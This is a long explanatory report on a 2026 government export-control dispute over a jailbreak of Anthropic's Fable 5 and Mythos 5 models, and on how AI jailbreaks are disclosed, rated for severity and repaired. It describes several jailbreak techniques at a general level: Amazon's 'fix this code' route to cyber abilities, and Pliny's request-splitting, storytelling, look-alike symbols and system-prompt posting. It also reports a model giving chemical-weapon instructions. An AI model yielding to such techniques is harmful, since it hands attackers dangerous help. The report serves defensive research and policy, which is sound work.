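The accounts of the timing can mostly be reconciled. A 90-minute deadline set at 1pm would have run out at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Axios' Anthropic source also says that Amodei and others kept talking to officials after they learned that export rules were coming. So there could have been both a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of argument. But the accounts of the morning conflict. One official says that talks had already been going on for hours early on Friday, while a source close to Anthropic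 told Fox Business that the deadline was given in the initial call.

Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its lead official on AI, made the alleged refusal public. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks presented this as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. He had also clashed with Anthropic before.

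Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the models voluntarily, and it argued in a statement that evening that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to do so. It is less clear whether the company refused to fix the flaw. Its new classifier wasn't ready until about two weeks later, so if the deadline was real, withdrawing the models was the only thing it could have done in time. According to its own source, Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. An official who wanted action could easily have taken that as a refusal, even if nobody at Anthropic said no.

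Anthropic had a good idea of what worried the government, though it apparently had to work this out for itself. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not specify the national security concern. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and by the evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

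### Why Americans lost access too

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not order the company to switch anything off, and US citizens in the United States could lawfully have gone on using Fable 5.

The order was difficult to comply with because it depended on nationality as well as location. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A company can often tell roughly where a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's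 foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

Some reports suggest that Anthropic could have kept the models available to US citizens. Albergotti wrote that the government had told Anthropic to limit access to US citizens and that the company "chose to remove the models from the market completely". He did not explain how it could have limited access this way, and later in the same article he wrote that the requirements had caused Anthropic to revoke access for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate their users' nationality. A company that already had such controls might have been able to comply without cutting off US citizens.

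Anthropic could have complied without a full shutdown more easily for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Only a small number of vetted organisations had Mythos 5, and in principle each could have limited it to employees who were US citizens. Setting that up would probably have taken longer than one Friday evening, and Anthropic's foreign staff would still have had to stop working on the model. For Fable 5, a mass-market product, Anthropic would have had to check users' identity documents. Anthropic's explanation for the full shutdown is plausible, at least for the first few days.

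### From impasse to partial return

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday: Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini. Meetings with the CIA and with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were also scheduled. Sacks had written that the issue "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

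The government's demands may have been one obstacle. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough if such safeguards could not be built. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

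Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to alter the list at any time.

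The letter removed the nationality problem for the listed organisations. Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list, which it could do. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. This was probably because the government could approve Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time, but anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns about jailbreaks.

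### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 30 June the Commerce Secretary announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own website and apps, and said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. The controls on Fable 5 had lasted 18 days, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* rounds down to two weeks.

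The model became available again with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique almost every time but also blocks harmless requests more often. If officials did demand safeguards that nobody could bypass, they accepted much weaker ones.

Anthropic also published a set of commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with them.
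- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the relevant officials. It will also share new safeguards, so that the government can test them independently, and show officials its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing.
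- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic wrote that these commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals. It did not say in its post whether the government made any of them a condition for lifting the controls. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a promise of cooperation immediately before easing the restrictions on Mythos 5, which suggests that such a promise helped the company. Early access alone might not have prevented the dispute, since Anthropic says the US government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June.

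Some previous users of Mythos 5 still had no access after the controls ended. On 1 July, only the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June could use it. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

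## How are flaws reported, and how is their severity judged?

In June, Anthropic called the Amazon finding narrow and officials called it a threat to national security, but there was no agreed scale for comparing the two claims. Ordinary software has a customary process for reporting flaws and a common score for their severity. AI developers have begun to copy both for jailbreaks, but the differences between models and ordinary software make this difficult.

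### How people report flaws in ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. In November 2021, for example, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used free library that programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. The vulnerability, nicknamed Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and an identifier in a shared public catalogue, CVE-2021-44228, so that everyone could refer to the same flaw. Details leaked in early December, about when the fix came out, and attackers began using the flaw before most organisations had installed the fix.

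The deadline, often 45 or 90 days, gives the company time to write a fix and limits how long it can delay. When several companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can notify them all and publish an advisory once fixes are ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

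The severity score, from 0 to 10, comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its Base metrics describe qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and for all users (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, 2023). Separate groups of metrics cover current threats and an individual organisation's circumstances.

Many organisations use only the CVSS Base score, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA now bases federal repair deadlines on a decision method instead of CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. The software industry has needed several measures, so a jailbreak score alone probably won't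 be enough either.

### Why jailbreaks fit this system badly

A jailbreak may work only some of the time, whereas a software company can usually reproduce a well-reported bug by repeating the steps. A useful jailbreak report therefore has to include how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded. It also needs a date, because the developer of a hosted model can change the classifiers overnight, and nobody outside the company can then test the old version.

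It can even be unclear whether an attempt succeeded. A model may stop refusing but give an answer too vague or too wrong to help anyone, and a grader that checks only for refusals will count this as a jailbreak. The bug-bounty company 0DIN scores the content instead. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a test on anthrax in which answers earn points for containing certain technical elements, and 0DIN accepts those that score at least 70%. This is a better test than checking for a refusal, though an answer could presumably mention the right elements and still get them wrong.

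A technique that works against one company's model may also work against others, as the jailbreaks in the CERT/CC note did, but the finder can't assume so. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks of the two weakest and none of the two strongest. A finder therefore has to try the technique on each company's model, which may break that company's terms of use. If the finder publishes as soon as one developer has fixed the problem, attackers can use the technique on models that are still vulnerable.

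The usual argument for publishing flaws is also weaker for hosted models. Users of ordinary software need to know about a flaw so they can install the update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The developer can therefore argue more easily against publishing, although publication still helps other developers and anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

No shared registry defines what counts as a jailbreak or assigns each one an identifier. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a good first step, but the tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

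### Reporting to the developer

Many companies run bug-bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to report flaws and usually pay for good reports. Anthropic has offered substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers must apply to join a programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity rating based on criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and it is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

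Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which began after the export controls ended, is much more open. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

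The programme doesn't pay, though. Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, people who find jailbreaks may be tempted to sell them on the black market. If so, an unpaid programme will appeal mostly to people who would have reported their findings anyway. The programme also doesn't cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step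 instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Legal risk may explain some of this silence. A company that records a report and does nothing creates evidence that could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this motive but do not show that it influenced any particular company. Finders face legal risks too, because trying to make a model produce harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use.

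### Government testers

Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI test models by arrangement with the developers, often before release, so their staff don't risk breaking the terms of use. They are also good at finding jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

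Testing by these bodies doesn't give outside researchers a way to report flaws. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try variations of it on other companies' models. Testing other companies' models would have been especially useful in June, because Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same. Anthropic has agreed to take part in the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities set up by the 2 June executive order.

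### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Some finders skip private reporting and post their results on social media. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful material about hacking and chemistry. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, he said he used several AI agents together. His methods reportedly included splitting up requests, telling stories and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. He also posted what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic does not treat revealing a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk.

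Anthropic told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. It said that some of the posted answers did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information anyone could find. The answers that did not come from Fable 5 may have come from its fallback, Opus 4.8, but Anthropic does not appear to have said so.

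Outsiders can't easily check either account. The most serious allegation was that Fable 5 had given guidance on exploiting low-level software vulnerabilities. Judging it would require the full conversations, proof of which model wrote each answer, and an expert to compare the answers with public sources. Anthropic has the records that would show which model answered, but it also has the most to lose. No neutral party has published such a review. Pliny's posts are good evidence that he got past some refusals, but they don't establish that he got past the classifiers.

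A public claim about a flaw can be useful even when it is wrong, because it puts pressure on the developer to explain what its safeguards do. But if the claim is right, the developer and attackers learn about the technique at the same time. This is why Anthropic also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords.

### What Amazon's route does to incentives

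Amazon followed the usual practice by telling Anthropic first, but the export controls came only three days after the launch. A software company normally has weeks or months to fix a flaw.

Going to the government clearly works for someone who finds a flaw and wants action. Even FAR.AI, which has many contacts, finds that developers listen to its reports but dispute their severity and decide alone whether and when to fix the problem. After the order, by contrast, Anthropic had a new classifier in about two weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think that Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks is open, while its programme for weapons is not, because of outside pressure rather than the size of the risk.

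But the June order could also discourage people from reporting the small flaws that developers find easiest to fix. A security professional who reports a modest bypass can no longer assume that the worst outcome is a stricter filter. If the report reaches officials, everyone might lose access to the model, including the person who reported the flaw and uses the model for defensive work.

Companies have different incentives from individual researchers. A company could now report a jailbreak to officials in the hope of getting a rival's best product taken off the market. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, so it could both lose and gain from such a report. There is no public evidence that it acted for commercial reasons, but governments should test such reports before relying on them.

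A researcher in one of the closed bounty programmes may not be free to tell governments about a flaw, as Amazon did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the non-disclosure agreements prevent this, and they want an explicit exception. Without one, officials will hear mainly from large companies that have government contacts and a stake in the outcome.

### How the draft severity scale works

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

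Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is the jailbreak's uplift over the tools that attackers already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good answers.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
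- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, for someone who already knows the technique. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

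If a finding scores zero on capability gain, graders rate it CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They may raise this level but never lower it. For example, they may raise it if the model has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws.

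*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to show how a score depends on the date. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the scoring would have continued. Breadth would have scored zero if the technique had worked only for this vulnerability. But graders could still have raised the final level, because Log4Shell was a critical vulnerability in very widely used software.

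If someone used a jailbreak to get the same result today, the finding would be CJS-0. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero. Although the model does the same thing in both cases, attackers now have other ways to do it.

Log4Shell's CVSS Base score is still 10.0 because CVSS rates the vulnerability, which remains just as dangerous on a server that nobody has updated. The CJS scale instead rates the jailbreak, which no longer gives attackers new information.

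### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table below applies the draft scale to the Amazon finding, based on each side's claims. The ratings are illustrative and unofficial. The second column uses the most serious version of the officials' account, in which the technique gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration | High, because no other public model had these abilities |
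| Breadth | Not scored | High, because the technique worked for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High if the model's answers were ready to use, lower if they needed work by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Disputable: anyone might type "fix this code", but Amazon had not made the technique public |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and CJS-4 if every axis gets the top score |

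The two sides disagree about capability gain, which graders must settle before the other axes count. They could therefore agree on everything the researchers typed and still rate the flaw at opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports a score of zero only for the easy examples in Amazon's report.

Under the draft, a small difference of opinion about capability gain could change the final level by more than it should. If a grader decided that Fable 5 had been slightly more useful than the weaker models and gave it the lowest score above zero, all four axes would count. The total could then rise quite a lot, because "fix this code" is a very easy prompt to think of and use.

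Discoverability is difficult to score too. Under the draft, a technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Both descriptions could have applied when Amazon first reported its finding. The full score seems more sensible, because Amazon's confidentiality would not have stopped anyone else from typing the same three words.

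### Objections to the scale

Developers have a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own products. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and suggests handing the work to an independent standards group. The rule that graders may not lower a level gives little protection, because it applies only after someone has scored the axes. A developer can get a low result just by scoring capability gain as zero.

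The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic proposed the scale straight after the dispute, in which it had based its defence on capability gain. But the idea is not just self-serving. CNAS published its own proposal four days before Anthropic outlined these criteria, and that proposal also gives low severity to a jailbreak that unlocks only what is already available. Published criteria also let outsiders argue with a score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to go further by letting an independent expert hear appeals and by publishing how often they overrule the expert.

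Some people may also object that the baseline changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that an ability that is advanced today may become common later. (The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.) If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, a jailbreak that scores highly in June could score zero by the end of the year even if nobody fixes it. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the models the graders used for comparison.

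A moving baseline also makes it easy for every company to avoid blame. If jailbreaks of five companies' models all produce the same dangerous exploit, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to what the other four provide. All five jailbreaks might then score zero, even though together they let anyone obtain the exploit. The scores depend partly on whether a rival's model counts as "available" when it also needs a jailbreak. Comparing a model with its rivals is still the right way to decide whether restricting that model alone would help, but it is a poor way to measure the danger all the models create together.

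The draft may also undervalue help for beginners. It reserves the top score on capability gain for jailbreaks that help experts, but a jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers could do more damage than one that saved a few experts some time. The FBI's warning about ARTEX was partly about people with little expertise. High scores for breadth and ease of weaponization could partly offset a lower score on capability gain, but neither axis measures the likely number of attackers.

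Finally, the four axes don't account for what the model is connected to. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a separate group of metrics for this, but the newsletter expects that most organisations won't do the extra work.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version and other scales

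Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but the publication could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

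The Forum's framework also has four axes, each with a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely it is to cause trouble. The combined rating runs from low to critical. A zero means that developers should deal with the jailbreak through their ordinary policies and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

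Two changes look like improvements. First, the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can count, so a jailbreak with almost no gain should not get a high rating just because it is easy to use. Second, the top score for capability gain is more clearly defined as the jailbroken model performing about as well as it would without safeguards. Anthropic could test this by giving the same tasks to a jailbroken Fable 5 and to Mythos 5.

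CNAS proposes a different set of axes for governments: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks is close to capability gain, and diffusion is close to discoverability. Depth is more distinctive because it measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. AISI first jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions and within days extended the jailbreak to tasks with many steps, so the jailbreak's depth score would have risen during the test.

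Bounty companies already use their own scales. 0DIN scores techniques from 0 to 10, with higher scores for those that affect more companies and models. In *JEF Framework Expansion*, 0DIN says it uses the score to sort hundreds of submissions a month. The bounty platform Intigriti uses CVSS for ordinary security flaws. Its *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* describes a separate table for harmful model output, which the company works out with each customer based on how much the output could harm that customer. OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used standards for web security, is developing a broader score for AI flaws, including poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of that project, thinks the project would be the natural place for a jailbreak scale.

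These scales can give the same finding very different scores. If a technique works on every major chatbot but produces only tutorial material, 0DIN would give it credit for affecting so many products, while Anthropic's draft would rate it CJS-0. Anthropic has already used its scale's term "critical" in the system card for Fable 5.1. The Forum invited comments on its version until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. No government is publicly known to have adopted either scale.

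## How is a flaw fixed, and what does the fix cost?

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak can fix it in several ways. The fastest fixes are usually the easiest to evade, so it makes sense to start with a quick one and follow it with a more thorough one. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The times below are rough estimates.

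| Repair | Time needed | What it stops | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Minutes, once the developer knows which accounts | One attacker | Open another account |
| Changing the model's instructions or adding a filter | Hours | Known wordings | Reword the request |
| Retraining a classifier | Days or weeks | The technique and some close variants | Look for a variant that the training examples did not cover |
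| Retraining the model | Weeks or months | The model's own willingness to help | Look for a weakness that the new training missed |
| Withdrawing a function | Minutes or hours | Everything that depends on the function | Use another function or another company's model |

Withdrawing a function is fast too, but it comes last because it takes the most away from harmless users.

### Quick fixes

Blocking an account leaves the flaw open to everyone else. It can also be slow, because the developer first has to work out which accounts belong to the attacker. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Blocking accounts would not have addressed the Amazon finding, because the researchers were not attackers and anyone else could have typed the same request.

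A developer can also rewrite the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Some evidence on this comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, and try to talk other players' models into granting access. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. When victims returned within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence 78% of the time. The success rate of similar attacks against those players then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. That is a useful gain for a few minutes' work, but the game ran on models that are now very old.

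Telling people about an attack can also spread it. The game showed players the full text of every attack on them, and within a week they reused 10.0% of the successful ones against someone else, compared with 0.03% of comparable attacks they had not received. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a security notice should describe the technique without printing the prompt.

Another quick fix is a filter that compares each request with known jailbreaks, but an attacker can reword the request until it no longer matches. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested this by having a language model swap synonyms into 1,440 jailbreaks of a small open-weight model, for up to 20 rounds. About 16% then got past the matching stage. Only 1.4% also got past a second check and worked on the model, compared with 4.9% of the original jailbreaks, possibly because the rewording removed whatever made them effective.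 A real attacker could do better, because the experiment stopped rewording a prompt as soon as the filter missed it, whether or not it still worked.

Rewording can also help the attacker. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated harmful requests with paraphrases of them in 44 languages. The paraphrases succeeded slightly more often against every model. Against Llama 3.3 70B, for example, they succeeded 6.1% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the translations.

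### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in about two weeks by training a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only attempts that use Amazon's technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, the programs it used or how much the wording varied. It says the model may still give some information in the few remaining cases, but judges that information too vague to help an attacker.

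An attacker who knows about the repair has no reason to keep using the blocked wording. The technique worked because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and other programming tasks also require this. For example, a model that translates an old program into a more secure language may have to recognise the unsafe parts. Anthropic's policy lists such translation as a benign use that the classifier should allow. There is no public evidence that attackers can get past the new classifier this way, but the 99% figure would not reflect it if they could.

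In a more informative test, people who had not seen the classifier's training examples would write new versions of the technique. Anthropic would then publish the share of these that the classifier blocked and the share of similar but harmless requests that it blocked.

The fix made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's policy treats as benign and the classifier was supposed to leave alone. Anthropic did not say how much more often this happens.

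Anthropic reports that CAISI praised the safeguards, but the praise covers both the old and new ones, so it is weak evidence of how well the fix works. Anthropic does not quote CAISI directly or give any of CAISI's results.

### Repairing a family of attacks from one example

Developers would like to see one jailbreak and block its relatives too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, worked out an early method for this:

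1. The developer finds one successful example of an attack.
2. A language model writes many similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The developer retrains a classifier on the example, the generated attacks and a set of harmless requests.

The researchers tried this on six types of attack against three models, including GPT-4o. On average, the retrained classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% for types of attack it had seen and by 93.6% for variants it had not. In one case, the examples it had seen used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

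These reductions left 0.4% of the original success rate for the known attacks and 6.4% for the variants, which is 16 times as much. The models are old and the attacks were not aimed at cybersecurity, so this ratio can't be assumed to hold for Fable 5. But the results show that a fix can score above 99% on a known technique and do noticeably worse on variants of it.

Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. The average attack success rate after retraining was about 1.3% with them, compared with 12% without them. A simpler fix, a filter that searched for text patterns written by a model, did well on known attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants than retraining did. Retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, although this may be partly because the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of harmless conversation.

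Peng and colleagues also point out that fast repair is suitable only when the developer notices the jailbreak before criminals use it and a single bad answer is not enough to cause great harm.

### Do these repairs last?

Later studies support retraining classifiers often. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining every week cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and the detector blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector labelled the new training examples itself, so retraining needed no extra human work.

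This worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly. A detector that labels its own examples will not learn from an attack it fails to recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool that separates the trick in a suspicious prompt from the harmful question, then tries the trick with other harmful questions to see whether it works generally. The tool found some new attacks the detector had missed, but it raised too many false alarms to block requests by itself. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, which is optimistic for a product as widely discussed as Fable 5.

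New kinds of attack can defeat a filter. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing filter, LlamaGuard, stopped as few as 12% of the jailbreaks missing from its training data. The study's adaptive filter flags requests that look unlike its training data and then learns from them. It reached full protection against a set of published attack methods, such as ciphers and role play, after a median of two updates, half as many as LlamaGuard needed.

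A developer can also try to anticipate new attacks by training an attacking model and a filter against each other. In *DARWIN* (2026), a filter trained this way caught 95.0% of harmful content on average across nine tests, more than any filter it was compared with. The catch rate does not measure how much harmless content the filter would block.

These results suggest that a retrained classifier usually stops more than the exact prompt that led to the retraining. None of the studies shows that it will withstand a skilled attacker who has time to study the new version.

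### Changing the model itself

Retraining the main model is slower. According to Piet and colleagues, the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct a model without retraining it. One method, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes while processing a request, to push it towards refusing. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of this method on small open-weight models. They started with harmful requests that each model had actually answered. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless requests with a similar structure or the same alarming words.

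On Google's Gemma 3 4B, one version of steering raised refusals of the harmful requests from 18.2% to 87.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. With another version, the model refused just as many harmful requests and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones.

Ordinary tests may not show this damage. One repair to Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only 0.07 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's answer rate on harmless requests similar to the blocked ones by 26.3 points. The developers of frontier models use different repairs, but they probably also need to test harmless requests of this kind to measure the damage.

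If no repair is ready, the developer can disable the function that the attack depends on. An email assistant that can't send messages can't forward someone's files, however the attacker words the planted instruction. Legitimate users lose the function too, and the attacker may find another way to get the data out. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely, which took less than five hours.

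### Making a blunt safeguard more precise

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every biology question. The classifier was a precaution, not a response to a reported flaw. It let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. But like a hasty repair, it made the model less useful, in this case for anyone who wanted help with biology.

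On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised version of the classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less.

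The 85% counts all biology requests passed to the weaker model, including any that the classifier correctly stopped. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how often the new version misses such research. That figure matters because, with a smaller safety margin, a jailbreak that once got answers only to harmless questions might now get answers to dangerous ones.

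Anthropic eased the cyber classifier with Fable 5.1 in September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says only that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

Anthropic told customers that part of the 60% reduction in blocks came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier did not necessarily become 60% more accurate. If half of the earlier blocks had been for such searches, permitting them would have halved the number of blocks even if the classifier judged other requests no better than before. But according to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable.

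The system card says that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The June repair had raised the false-positive rate above the launch level, so Anthropic seems to have more than reversed that increase within about two months. The new safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

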